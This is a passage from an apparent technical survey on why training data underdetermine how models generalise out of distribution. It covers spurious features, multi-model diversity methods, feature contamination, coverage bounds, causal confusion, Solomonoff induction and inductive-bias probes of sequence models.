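subject to βᵀCₑ^(−1/2)μₑ giving every class the same probability, for every e.

Here ℓ is the usual classification loss. Multiplying by Cₑ^(−1/2) gives all the features the same spread and removes the correlations between them. Subtracting the average would also help, but the average in a new environment is unknown. The constraint instead makes the model give every class equal probability at the average input of each training environment, so a shift in the average should have little effect on predictions in other environments.

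The covariance of a new environment is unknown, so DARE uses the average of the training adjustments. If unlabelled inputs from the new environment are available, it can use their covariance instead. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, under their model of how environments differ, this gives the lowest possible worst-case risk over a certain set of test environments. Environments in this set may differ without limit in directions in which the training environments already vary, but only slightly in other directions. In experiments on frozen features, DARE matched or beat earlier methods. Several methods that had given disappointing results when used to train a whole network also beat ERM when used to train only the last layer.

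Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that features can be good enough for prediction without corresponding to anything meaningful, so this view does not require the learned representation to be true.

### Training several rules at once

If a network has never learned the intended feature, the developer can try to make it learn more features. One way is to train several models that all fit the training data but disagree elsewhere, and then choose among them. Changing the random seed is not enough to make the models disagree. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) trained 32 models with different seeds on collages of four small pictures, where any one of the pictures was enough to predict the label perfectly. All 32 models used only the picture of a handwritten digit.

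Their remedy penalises models for responding to the same features. The gradient of a model's output with respect to its input shows how strongly the output responds to each feature. For two models g₁ and g₂, the penalty at a training point h is the product

∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h),

which is large when both respond to the same things. For a linear classifier, the gradient is just the list of weights. In the earlier example with training inputs (3, 1) and (−3, −1), two copies of the default classifier with weights (3, 1) have a product of 10. A classifier with weights (1, 0) and another with weights (0, 1) have a product of zero, and both still classify every training example correctly.

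Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, compare predictions instead of gradients. Their network has one shared body and several last layers, called heads. It learns from labelled training data and from unlabelled inputs of the kind it will meet later, the target inputs. The full objective is

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ D(pᵢ ‖ p).

The first term is the training loss of each head fᵢ. The second is the mutual information between the predictions of each pair of heads on the target inputs:

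I(fᵢ, fⱼ) = Σ P(a, b) log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

where P(a, b) is how often head i answers a while head j answers b, and the sum covers all pairs of answers. It is zero when knowing one head's answer is no help in guessing the other's. A head could also bring it to zero by giving every target input the same answer. The third term prevents this by penalising any difference (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D) between the mix of answers pᵢ that a head gives and an expected mix p. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

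Suppose every cat photo in training has a red pixel and every dog photo a yellow one, while the target photos contain all four combinations equally often. If one head classifies by the animal and the other by the pixel, each pair of predictions occurs a quarter of the time, and the mutual information is log(0.25/(0.5 × 0.5)) = 0. If both heads classify by the pixel, it is log 2, or about 0.69. It is also 0.69 if the two heads always make opposite predictions. This is intended, because opposite heads still rely on the same feature even though they disagree on every photo.

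Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, do reward outright disagreement. They train one model normally, then train a second to fit the same data with an added penalty on each unlabelled OOD input:

−log [ p₁(cat) p₂(dog) + p₁(dog) p₂(cat) ],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities. If the first model is 90% sure of "cat", the penalty is 1.71 when the second is too, and 0.20 when the second is 90% sure of "dog". This suits inputs on which the candidate rules conflict. On a cat with a red pixel both rules ought to say "cat", and the penalty pushes the second model towards a mistake that the training loss then has to prevent. The method also assumes that some rule is among the best possible both in training and on the OOD inputs. That holds for an exact tie, but not when the shortcut fits the training data better than the intended rule, as with the ink marks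 on skin lesions.

How well such methods recover hidden features depends on how hard the features are. Lee and colleagues compared two such methods on the four-part collages. For each part, they took whichever model or head best predicted the label from that part alone, a task on which guessing would score 50%.

| | Digit | House number | Clothing | CIFAR-10 photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with only that part informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
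| Gradient penalty, 16 models | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| Mutual-information penalty, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |

Both methods found features that ordinary training ignores, but the rule for the photo was still poor. The results were better on Waterbirds with bird and background perfectly tied in training. There the chosen head of a two-headed network reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, against 7.0% for ERM and 34.8% for two independently trained models. With only four labelled target photos, it beat last-layer retraining with 128. (It had also seen unlabelled target photos. With a larger balanced set, Kirichenko and colleagues got 89.9% from a network that had trained on similarly tied photos.)

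The gain was small on chest X-rays. X-rays of collapsed lungs often show the drain that doctors insert as treatment, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. Among patients without a drain, the chance that the model ranked a patient with a collapsed lung above one without rose from 71.7% to 73.7%.

### The cost of choosing

Suppose training produces eight candidate rules, one of which is right everywhere. A developer finds an unlabelled photo that four candidates call a cat and four call a dog, and asks a person to label it. The answer eliminates four candidates. A second photo that splits the remaining four in half leaves two, and a third leaves one. Each binary label can at best halve the list, so eight candidates need three labels, and a thousand need ten.

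With eight candidate rules, finding the right one takes three labels in the best case, where each photo splits the remaining candidates evenly. If each available photo only distinguishes one candidate from all the others, the search may take seven labels. Photos picked at random fall between these cases. If every wrong rule errs on half of all inputs, each random label has an even chance of ruling it out, and after eight labels the chance that any of the seven wrong rules still fits is at most 7/2⁸, or about 3%.

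Lee and colleagues give a more general guarantee, which does not assume that any candidate is perfect. To find the best of N candidates with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m = 2(ln 2N + ln(1/δ)) / Δ²

random labels, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best candidate and the second best. With eight candidates, δ = 5% and Δ = 0.5, that comes to 47 labels. If Δ is only 0.1, it comes to more than 1,100. In their experiments they labelled the 16 target inputs on which the heads disagreed most, and on the joined digits and photos a single label was enough.

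Few labels are needed here only because training has already shortened the list of candidate rules. Three kinds of unseen photo with two possible answers each also allow eight rules, but if all eight are still candidates, choosing between them means labelling every kind. Inductive bias has to exclude most of the possible rules. It may also exclude the right one, in which case three labels will still select one of the eight on the list, and only further labels would show that it is wrong.

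A person can sometimes choose between heads without labelling any examples. Lee and colleagues produced heat maps of the image regions that influenced each head. The maps showed one head responding to the digit and the other to the photo, so a person who already knew that the photo mattered could choose the second head.

Test-time adaptation is meant to work without outside judgement. It adjusts a trained network on unlabelled test inputs, usually to lower the entropy of its predictions, which makes them more confident. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran one such method on blurred photos with five random seeds. The final entropy varied only from 0.241 to 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy, so confidence was no guide to which run to keep.

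Shamsi and colleagues therefore adapt several copies of the network, use penalties like those above to make them differ, and average their predictions. This improved accuracy by about 1–4% over earlier methods. Averaging makes the outcome depend less on chance, but it does not identify the intended rule when the copies use different rules to assign the label.

Teney and colleagues argue that outside information is unavoidable, and that the real advantage of training several models is that this information is needed only at the end, when someone picks one. Invariance methods, by contrast, need an environment label on every training example.

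| Method | Needed besides labelled training examples |
|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | A small held-out set, balanced by label and spurious feature |
| Domain-adjusted regression | Environment labels, and new environments that vary much as the old ones did |
| Gradient penalty | A few OOD labels or an expert's inspection, to choose a model |
| Mutual-information penalty | Unlabelled target inputs, then a few labels or an inspection |
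| Agreement penalty | Unlabelled OOD inputs, then some labels if one model is to be chosen |

Building the balanced set requires knowing which feature is spurious. The methods that train several models do not require this in advance, which makes them more useful when nobody has yet noticed the shortcut. (Concept ablation, which a later section covers, applies a related idea to the fine-tuning of language models.)

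### Feature contamination

Selection works only if the network computes the intended feature in a form that still works on new inputs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, tested this by training a network to copy good features. The teacher was a large pre-trained model such as CLIP, which learned from a huge collection of captioned images and performs unusually well on new kinds of photo. The student had the same architecture but started from random weights, and it learned to reproduce the teacher's representation of each training image. They then fitted a last layer to each network on ordinary training data and tested both on OOD images.

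The students were about as accurate as their teachers on ordinary test images. On OOD versions of ImageNet, they did better than networks trained in the usual way but closed only about half the gap between those networks and the teachers. They did worse still on photos from wildlife cameras and on a collection that mixes photos with other styles of image. Spurious correlations in the teacher's representation cannot easily explain this, because they should have harmed teacher and student alike. But a student that matches its teacher on every training image can still differ from it on other images, so the training set is ambiguous about representations as well as labels.

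Zhang and colleagues propose a mechanism by which networks learn features unrelated to the label. A simplified version has one hidden unit and two features. The core feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the background brightness is 0.5 for both. The unit is a ReLU (it outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative), and its output counts towards "cat".

A unit without the ReLU would learn from both classes. Each cat would push its weights in the direction (1, 0.5), to raise the score, and each dog would push them in the direction (1, −0.5), to lower it. The brightness components would cancel, leaving a weight on the core feature alone. But a ReLU unit that is active only on cats gets no update from dogs, so its weights grow in proportion to (1, 0.5). The unit therefore learns brightness, even though brightness does not predict the label.

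This does no harm in training. With weights (1, 0.5), the unit outputs 1.25 for a cat and zero for a dog. But if the brightness falls to −3 at test time, the weighted sum for a cat is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the unit outputs zero for cats as well as dogs. The same happens to a matching unit for dogs, with weights (−1, 0.5), so no choice of last layer could separate cats from dogs.

The full theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer and many background features, whose small shifts add up. It holds even though the core features predict the label perfectly and the background features are independent of the label, and a penalty on large weights doesn't change the result. Linear networks provably do not behave this way. Zhang and colleagues present evidence linking the mechanism to deep networks, but the proof doesn't cover deep networks.

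Last-layer retraining works best when a feature is correlated with the label in training and the test inputs recombine familiar parts, such as known birds on known backgrounds. Feature contamination can occur without this correlation, and it harms performance when the background takes values that were absent from training. A balanced set of familiar backgrounds would not reveal the problem, because the contaminated units work well on those backgrounds.

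The experiments are also compatible. Rosenfeld's cheating layer was fitted with labels from the test environment, while the students' last layers were fitted only to training data, so refitting them with test labels might recover some of the students' lost accuracy. But the teachers' last layers were also fitted without test labels and did much better. At least part of the difference therefore comes from the features, which the students had learned from far less varied data than the teachers had.

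## Whether unlimited data would settle the question

The teacher models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had learned from far more varied images than their students, and they performed better on new kinds of photo. Unlimited data would remove every error caused by an unlucky sample, because it would determine the training distribution exactly. But inductive bias could still matter, because the training distribution may not determine the right predictions outside it, or what would happen if someone intervened.

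### Rare inputs and missing ones

Unlimited data fix the rule only on the support of the training distribution. Aaronson and colleagues use their coverage ratio, ρ, which measures how well the training data cover the test inputs, to work out how much data a learner needs there. If the candidate rules include the true one and have VC dimension d, it is enough to have

m = (C·d / ερ) · log(1/(δερ))

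examples, where C is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits them all is then wrong on at most ε of the test inputs. When ρ is 1, this is the learning theorem from the 1980s.

Suppose foggy photos make up one in a million training examples and one in ten test examples, and nothing else changes. For any ε up to 10%, ρ is then 10⁻⁶/10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁵, so the factor 1/ρ raises the bound 100,000-fold. With ε at 5% and δ at 1%, the logarithm also grows from 7.6 to 19.1, so a bound of 10,000 examples becomes about 2.5 billion. That many examples are sufficient but may not all be necessary. Still, a learner needs about three million examples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one foggy photo.

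The ratio ρ also depends on how many errors we accept. If we allow errors on 20% of the test inputs, ρ rises to about 0.56, because a rule can then get every foggy photo wrong and still meet the target.

With unlimited data, any ρ above zero is enough. At ρ = 0 the formula divides by zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee, and Aaronson and colleagues think ρ may well be zero in most cases people care about. The learner may still succeed in those cases, as with the yellow pixel, but only because of its bias.

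An older approach, from the field of domain adaptation, bounds the test error by the training error plus a term for how well the candidate rules can tell training inputs from test inputs. Aaronson and colleagues point out that this term can reach its maximum even in easy cases. For example, a rule that checks the top-left pixel separates the red-pixel photos from the yellow-pixel ones perfectly, so the bound is useless even though nobody expects this change to cause problems.

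### One prediction for two climates

The theorem about ρ assumes that the same rule is right in training and at test time. A well-known argument against relying on scale concerns cases where the right rule differs between the two. It adapts a remark in Krueger and colleagues' work on risk extrapolation. *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, an online exchange, quotes the argument at length and disputes it.

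A model sees whether a person is wearing shorts and predicts whether that person will buy ice cream. It doesn't see the weather. Among people in shorts, 90% buy ice cream when it is sunny and 25% when it is not. If s is the share of shorts-wearers who are in the sun, then

P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.9s + 0.25(1 − s).

The right prediction is 77% in a town where s is 80% and 38% in a town where s is 20%. A model trained on equal numbers of shorts-wearers from both towns will predict 57.5%, which is 19.5 points too low in the first town and 19.5 too high in the second. More data from the same mixture will only reduce the uncertainty around 57.5%. If 90% of the data come from the second town, the prediction is about 42%, which is still wrong in both towns.

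People in shorts are common in both towns, but the hidden weather changes the relation between input and label. Better coverage therefore does not solve the problem, even if data are collected from every place where the model will be used.

Aaronson and colleagues have a version of their theorem for data that no rule predicts perfectly. If training and test inputs match on the features in use, the test error is at most

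opt + λ + ε,

where opt is the lowest training error any candidate can achieve and λ is the lowest sum of training and test error for a single candidate. Suppose a learner trains on shorts-wearers in the first town and has to give yes-or-no answers in the second. "They will buy ice cream" is wrong 23% of the time in the first town and 62% in the second, while "they won't" is wrong 77% and 38% of the time. So opt is 23% and λ is 85%, and the bound comes to more than 100%. Unlimited data shrink only ε.

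The published argument mistakenly weights the two figures by P(Z), the overall chance of sun. The correct weight is P(Z | X = 1), the chance of sun when someone is wearing shorts. Suppose that in the first town 40% of days are sunny, and that people wear shorts on 60% of sunny days and 10% of other days. Out of 100 days, a typical person wears shorts on 24 sunny days and 6 other days, so s is 80% and the right prediction is 77%. Weighting by P(Z) would give 51%. The conclusion still holds, because either weight can differ between towns.

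However, 51% is the share of people who would buy ice cream if someone made everybody wear shorts whatever the weather, assuming that sun is the only thing that influences both clothing and appetite. In the notation of causal inference, this is P(Y | do(X = 1)), where "do" means that someone sets X to 1 rather than only observing it.

The argument ends with the claim that without environment labels, ordinary training "can never learn a non-causally confused model". A causally confused model is mistaken about what causes what. This conclusion conflates two separate claims.

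No single prediction from shorts alone can suit both towns, even if it comes from a meteorologist who knows that the sun explains both the shorts and the ice cream. If she hears only that somebody in one of the two towns is wearing shorts, she also has to answer 57.5%. Being wrong in each town is therefore not evidence that a model has misunderstood the causes.

The other claim, that the model has the causes wrong, does not follow. One model might treat shorts as a cause of appetite, while another might represent the sun as the cause of both and average over the unobserved weather. Both would predict 57.5% and have the same loss, so the training set is ambiguous about causes, just as red-pixel photos are ambiguous about yellow pixels. A model could therefore learn the right causes, but ordinary training wouldn't reward it for doing so.

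Once somebody acts on the model, it matters which of the two training produced. In the first town, 77% of people in shorts buy ice cream, compared with about 40% of everyone else. A seller who took the shorts to be the cause would hand out free pairs, expecting to turn 40% into 77%, but if shorts have no effect on appetite, sales would not change. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* makes the same point about language models. Learning to predict a fixed collection of text gives a model P(X | Y), but to act, it needs P(X | do(A)), the probability of an outcome given its own action.

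### Clues about the hidden variable

The shorts example contains artificially little information. The critic in *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* replies that a deep network can infer hidden variables, such as one that explains shorts, sunscreen and ice cream together. The compression argument explains why a network might do this, since one hidden variable can replace many separate links.

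Suppose people put on sunscreen on 90% of sunny days and 5% of other days, and wear sunglasses at the same rates. Suppose also that only the weather links these habits to each other and to the ice cream. The table gives the correct prediction for a person in shorts.

| What else the model sees | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 38% |
| Sunscreen | 89% | 78% |
| Sunscreen and sunglasses | 90% | 89% |
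| Sunscreen but no sunglasses | 82% | 46% |

When two clues agree, the gap between the towns falls from 39 points to less than one, so a single model trained on the pooled data would do well in both without knowing which town a person came from. When the clues conflict, the gap is still over 35 points. The reply succeeds as an objection to the claim about prediction wherever the inputs contain enough clues. A page of text often contains many small clues to its place, period and author.

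One of the argument's authors answered that a model trained on fixed data can form hypotheses about hidden variables but can never know which are correct without environment labels or interventions. The critic had mentioned Mendel, who inferred hereditary factors that he could not see. The author pointed out that Mendel needed to intervene to find them, by choosing which pea plants to cross.

This answer is too strong for predictions, as the table shows, but it is right about causes. Wearing shorts might put people into a hidden holiday mood, which then leads them to use sunscreen and buy ice cream. With suitable numbers, this story gives the same data as the one in which the sun causes all three. A learner with unlimited records of shorts, sunscreen and ice cream could discover that a hidden variable connects them, but not whether the shorts cause it or result from it. Environment labels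 would help only if the environments differ in the right ways.

### Reading about experiments

Defenders of scaling also point out that language models are trained on text about causes, including textbooks, medical trials and everyday explanations. To predict such text well, a model has to learn that correlation is not causation, and many particular facts, such as that the moon causes tides. Most of what an educated adult knows about causes also comes from reading, not from running experiments.

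Those who make this argument accept that models will probably learn to imitate the way people talk about causes, and that this takes some causal reasoning. They doubt that what the models learn will be robust, and doubt even more that models will use it in their own internal reasoning. Others have objected that people start with an advantage, because small children experiment by dropping things, pushing things and testing their parents' limits. The reply is that such experiments teach basic physics but little about how several uncertain variables are related. Adults who have never studied statistics still mistake correlations for causes all the time.

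The defenders are right that a fixed collection of text can contain records of interventions, such as a report that a town gave away free shorts and sold no extra ice cream. The theorems that rule out learning causes from observation therefore do not apply directly to a model trained on such reports. But the training loss only requires the model to predict the report. The model may answer questions about the trial correctly and still rely on the correlation between shorts and ice cream sales when recommending a sales strategy, because few training texts would penalise the inconsistency.

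A learner can get the missing kind of data more directly by acting and observing the results. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* suggests that, for this reason, training models on their ongoing interactions with users and the world could drive further gains. Developers now routinely do this in part, using reinforcement learning on tasks where a language model acts and receives the results. Coverage is still a problem, because the model learns only the effects of the actions it tries, in the settings where it tries them.

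### Solomonoff induction

An ideal learner with unlimited computing power might escape the difficulty if it came only from the limits of real networks. The usual candidate is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It predicts a sequence one bit at a time by taking a weighted average of the predictions of all possible computer programs. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs start with more weight. Each program then gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts.

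The guarantee for this learner is remarkably simple. Measure a predictor's loss on a sequence x by

L = −Σ log₂(probability it gave to the bit that came next).

Because the learner averages over all programs, the probability it gives to the whole sequence is at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that any particular program gives. Taking logarithms,

L(learner) − L(program) ≤ ℓ.

Suppose a 1,000-bit program predicts a sequence perfectly. The program's loss is zero, so the learner's total loss is at most 1,000 bits, however long the sequence goes on. The learner incurs at least one bit of loss each time it gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. If the program produces its sequence partly by chance, the same inequality limits the expected total gap between the learner's probabilities and the true ones, so the learner's probabilities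 converge to the true ones. These results don't require the later part of the sequence to resemble the earlier part, and the inequality contains no coverage ratio.

But every term in the sum concerns a bit that actually came next. Suppose the sequence consists of red-pixel photos, each followed by its label. The programs for "cat" and "cat XOR yellow pixel" give the same probability to every label, so the ratio of their weights never changes. If the XOR program is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the other's weight at the start and after a trillion photos. In a programming language with "cog" built in, the XOR program might be 20 bits shorter, and the ratio would stay at about a million to one in its favour. The inequality holds for both learners, but it does not constrain what either would answer about a yellow-pixel cat, because the sequence never includes one.

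If such a cat does turn up, the second learner will confidently label it a dog, lose about 20 bits, and abandon the XOR program once it receives the correct label. The guarantee permits this loss because 20 bits is a small part of the total. Such a guarantee is good enough when a single mistake does little harm and the learner always receives the right answer afterwards. A network with frozen weights gets no such correction and may keep making the same mistake.

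In a recent defence of Solomonoff induction, Ebtekar and colleagues grant that simplicity depends on the language, and that a suitable choice of language can make a universal learner prefer any sequences of a given length. So they replace simplicity with accessibility, meaning how short a pointer to a rule can be, given all the information the learner already has. For example, three words are enough to point to the whole text of *Hamlet* for someone who has memorised it, while someone who has never come across it needs the full play.

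Formally, they give the ideal learner access to a store q of everything the observer knows. They prove that its extra loss compared with any other predictor p, on any sequence x, is at most

MI^q(p : x)

plus a constant. This is the algorithmic mutual information, which measures how much p's code contains about x that is not already in q. No short program can create such information from nothing. A predictor that does much better than the ideal learner must therefore have had part of the answer built in.

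One of their examples shows why this is appealing. A function on the numbers 0 to 18 has the values f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. One candidate is f(x) = x. Another is the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19, which also fits these values but gives f(0) = 9. Anyone can write a predictor that settles on the first function after seeing only f(4) = 4. But nobody has an accessible way to pick out the second until all three values are known, because its formula is built from them.

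This is a good reason to bet on the first function, and it answers Goodman better than an appeal to simplicity alone. If q includes what people know about cameras and cats, the XOR rule is hard to reach from q. But the theorem guarantees only that no realistic alternative will do much better over the sequence that actually occurs. Ebtekar and colleagues say they cannot be sure the ideal learner will predict accurately.

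Real networks can at best approximate Solomonoff induction, because no computer can carry it out exactly. Researchers have trained networks to do this on the output of random programs, but Ebtekar and colleagues note that fitting even these data "still allows for arbitrary behaviour on unseen inputs". If the networks nevertheless do well on unseen inputs, their success must be partly due to a bias they had before training. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a possible source of this bias, a proof that in wide networks an unusually large share of the possible weights computes functions that much narrower networks could also compute. They add that a narrow network is not quite the same as a short program.

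### Language models with the same loss

Ordinary language models have the same problem in a form that researchers can test. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) studies autoregressive models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the preceding ones. If an opening never occurs in the training distribution, that distribution doesn't determine how the opening should continue, just as the training data don't determine the right answer on a yellow-pixel photo. Two models can match the training distribution perfectly and continue that opening in completely different ways.

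They trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, like the strings of zeros and ones that Yang and colleagues used. Two rules together describe these strings: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. The opening "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training, but a model could still satisfy the first rule by adding two b's and stopping. Across 20 random seeds, the trained models balanced the letters in 43.7% of such cases, and untrained models never did.

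Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more versions with an extra objective for these impossible openings, one to balance the letters and one not to. All three versions reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they balanced the letters. This shows that the ordinary loss does not determine this behaviour, but not that ordinary training is likely to produce either extreme. The 43.7% is a measure of inductive bias. It is well above zero, so the bias favours the first rule, but the models broke that rule more often than they kept it.

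One could object that real text has no strictly impossible openings. Any string might turn up somewhere on the internet, if only as a typing error. When every sequence has a probability above zero, unlimited data do determine all the continuations. Reizinger and colleagues answer with a weaker notion that they call ε-non-identifiability. A property of a distribution p is ε-non-identifiable if some other distribution q lacks the property even though

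KL(p ‖ q) ≤ ε.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on the left is a model's average extra loss when it predicts with q but the data come from p.

For example, suppose a kind of prompt makes up one in a billion training sequences, and its correct continuation has a probability of 90% and a wrong one 10%. A model that swaps these two probabilities is usually wrong on those prompts. Its loss on them rises by about 1.76 (in natural-log units), but its average loss rises by only 1.76 billionths. That difference is too small to notice in practice, and training would do almost nothing to remove it.

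Reizinger and colleagues prove a result of this kind for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Earlier work had shown that a model that exactly matches a certain artificial distribution will learn in context, given enough examples. Reizinger and colleagues construct another model that comes arbitrarily close to that distribution but answers sufficiently long prompts incorrectly. Long prompts of any particular form are so rare that wrong answers to them barely raise the model's loss. The construction is artificial, and real language models do learn in context, so something besides low loss must explain why.

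Even a model's outputs on every possible input would not determine its weights. Two networks can compute exactly the same function with different weights, like the two that produced the same image of a skull in Kumar and colleagues' work. Reizinger and colleagues point out that such networks may respond differently to further training on the same new data, a difference that no test of their current outputs could reveal beforehand.

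### What a robust agent must have learned

The arguments so far concern what a learner can get from data. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, instead assume that an agent already makes good decisions under a wide range of changes to its environment, and prove that it must have learned a causal model of that environment.

The proof shows how to infer the causal model from the agent's decisions. For example, an ideal ice-cream seller in the first town must decide whether to prepare a cone for the next customer. If she prepares one, she gains 1 if the customer wants it and loses 1 if not, so she should prepare it when the chance that the customer wants it is above one half. We tell her what we are about to change and watch what she does.

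Suppose the ice cream seller prepares cones only when the chance that the customer wants ice cream is above one half. We tell her that we will put the customer in shorts with probability u, and otherwise make sure the customer doesn't want ice cream. Putting the customer in shorts leaves the chance of wanting ice cream at 51%, so the overall chance is 0.51u, and the seller starts preparing cones when u passes 0.98. She switches at the same point if we say we will take the customer's shorts away instead. If we say we will make the sun shine, the overall chance is 0.9u, so she switches at about 0.56. From her decisions alone, we can conclude that shorts don't affect appetite and that sun does, and by how much.

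Richens and Everitt generalise this in their first theorem, which covers an agent that decides optimally under every mixture of local interventions. A local intervention changes one variable without regard to the values of the others, for example by fixing, shifting or reversing it. For almost all decision problems of the kind they consider, the agent's decisions determine the whole causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect how well it does. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes how much an outcome varies but not its average.

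A second theorem covers imperfect agents. If the agent's decisions always come within δ of the best achievable result, we can recover an approximate causal model whose errors grow in proportion to δ for small δ, though we may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under all these changes.

The theorems rest on strong conditions. The agent's decision must not influence the variables that determine its success, which holds for classification but not for most tasks that involve acting over time. Richens and Everitt expect the proofs to extend to such tasks. The agent must also cope with changes to every relevant variable, including those it cannot observe, although it may know which change has occurred. Knowing this makes its task easier, so an agent that had to work out the change for itself would need to know at least as much. Richens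 and Everitt expect that we could recover only part of the causal model from an agent that copes with fewer changes.

"Learned a causal model" here means that the agent's decisions under all the possible changes contain the same information as a causal model. An enormous table listing the right decision for every change would qualify, even if nothing in it looked like a graph of causes.

The theorem shows that agents need causal models to do well in many environments. It assumes that the agent is already robust, so it does not imply that training on any amount of data will produce a robust agent. Training agents in more and more environments, as developers now do, is therefore not guaranteed to produce causal models. As Richens and Everitt point out, such training gives an agent an incentive to learn the causal model, but the agent cannot learn a model that its training data do not identify.

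The theorem, combined with the limits on what data can reveal, gives a reason for pessimism. In the animal shelter example, half the animals are cats, and 91% of the animals with pointed ears are cats. Suppose a vet now reshapes every animal's ears at random. Because species causes ear shape, pointed ears no longer carry any information about species, and the share of cats among animals with pointed ears falls to 50%. If ear shape caused species, the share would still be 91%, because changing the animals' ears would also change their species. Unlimited labelled photos from before the operation fit both causal directions equally well, so a learner with only those photos and no further assumptions cannot be sure of giving the right answer afterwards.

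Richens and Everitt say that adapting to new data involves a hidden causal discovery problem. Data from the new setting can help to solve it, sometimes even without labels. For instance, if pointed ears become rarer when cats do, that is evidence that species affects ear shape and not the reverse. An agent may also be robust because it started with a bias towards the correct causal explanation, even though its training data would have fitted the wrong one just as well. The theorem would hold for that agent too, since it concerns what a robust agent knows, regardless of where the knowledge came from.

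## Whether large sequence models recover the mechanism behind their data

Richens and Everitt infer an agent's causal model from its decisions under many different changes. Researchers can test a trained sequence model in a similar way, by giving it a little new information and seeing how it fills in the rest. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) takes its main example from astronomy. Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had found that orbits are ellipses. Newton's law of gravity gives the same orbits, but it can also be used to calculate other things, such as how strongly the sun pulls on the planet. A model that predicts orbits well might have learned either Kepler's ellipses or Newton's law.

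### The inductive bias probe

Their test starts from a candidate world model, which is a set of states and a rule that assigns a state to every input. In their simplest case, a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions, and each move is a step left, a step right or a pause. The input is the list of moves so far, and the state is the walker's current position. For example, "right, right, left" and "right, pause, pause" both lead to position 2.

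The probe has four steps:

1. Pretrain a model to predict the next move in many such lists.
2. Toss a coin for each position to give it a label of 0 or 1, then label 100 lists of moves by the positions they lead to.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on those 100 examples and record its answers for other lists.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 100 copies, each with its own small data set.

Vafa and colleagues compare the answers with each other rather than scoring them for accuracy, because the world model may allow several ways to extend a small data set. If the model relies on position, each copy should give the same answer to any two lists that lead to the same position, although that answer will vary from copy to copy. Lists that lead to different positions should get unrelated answers. Each property has a score from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). A model that gave every list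 the same answer would get a perfect score on the first property but fail on the second.

When the outputs are numbers, the similarity between the answers to inputs a and b is

−(average over data sets D of (m_D(a) − m_D(b))²),

where m_D is the copy fine-tuned on data set D. The benchmark is an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

The inductive bias probe shows what a network relies on when it learns something new from a few examples, whereas an ordinary probe shows what the network represents.

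### Planetary orbits

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the coordinates of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

They then fine-tuned 100 copies on simple functions of the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). The copies tended to give similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

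A more direct test used Newton's formula for the force between a planet and its sun,

F = G·m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. The team fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size of the force and then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). For an oracle that received the true state, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

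A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the transformer could not have worked out the force from the positions alone. But the fine-tuning data included the force at two moments in every test system, and the masses stay constant within a system, so the transformer only had to work out the effect of distance. Vafa and colleagues also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion does carry information about both masses. The regression then gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

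The formulas are good evidence that the predictions did not follow Newton's law, but not that the network was computing cosines, because symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of numbers.

### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also tested models trained on the walker's moves and on games of Othello, a board game whose state is the arrangement of black and white tiles. After pretraining, nearly every model's top prediction was a legal move at least 99% of the time. The table gives both probe scores for three kinds of network. "Untrained" networks started fine-tuning from random weights.

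| Network | Walker: same state, same answer | Walker: different states, unrelated answers | Othello: same state, same answer | Othello: different states, unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
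| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
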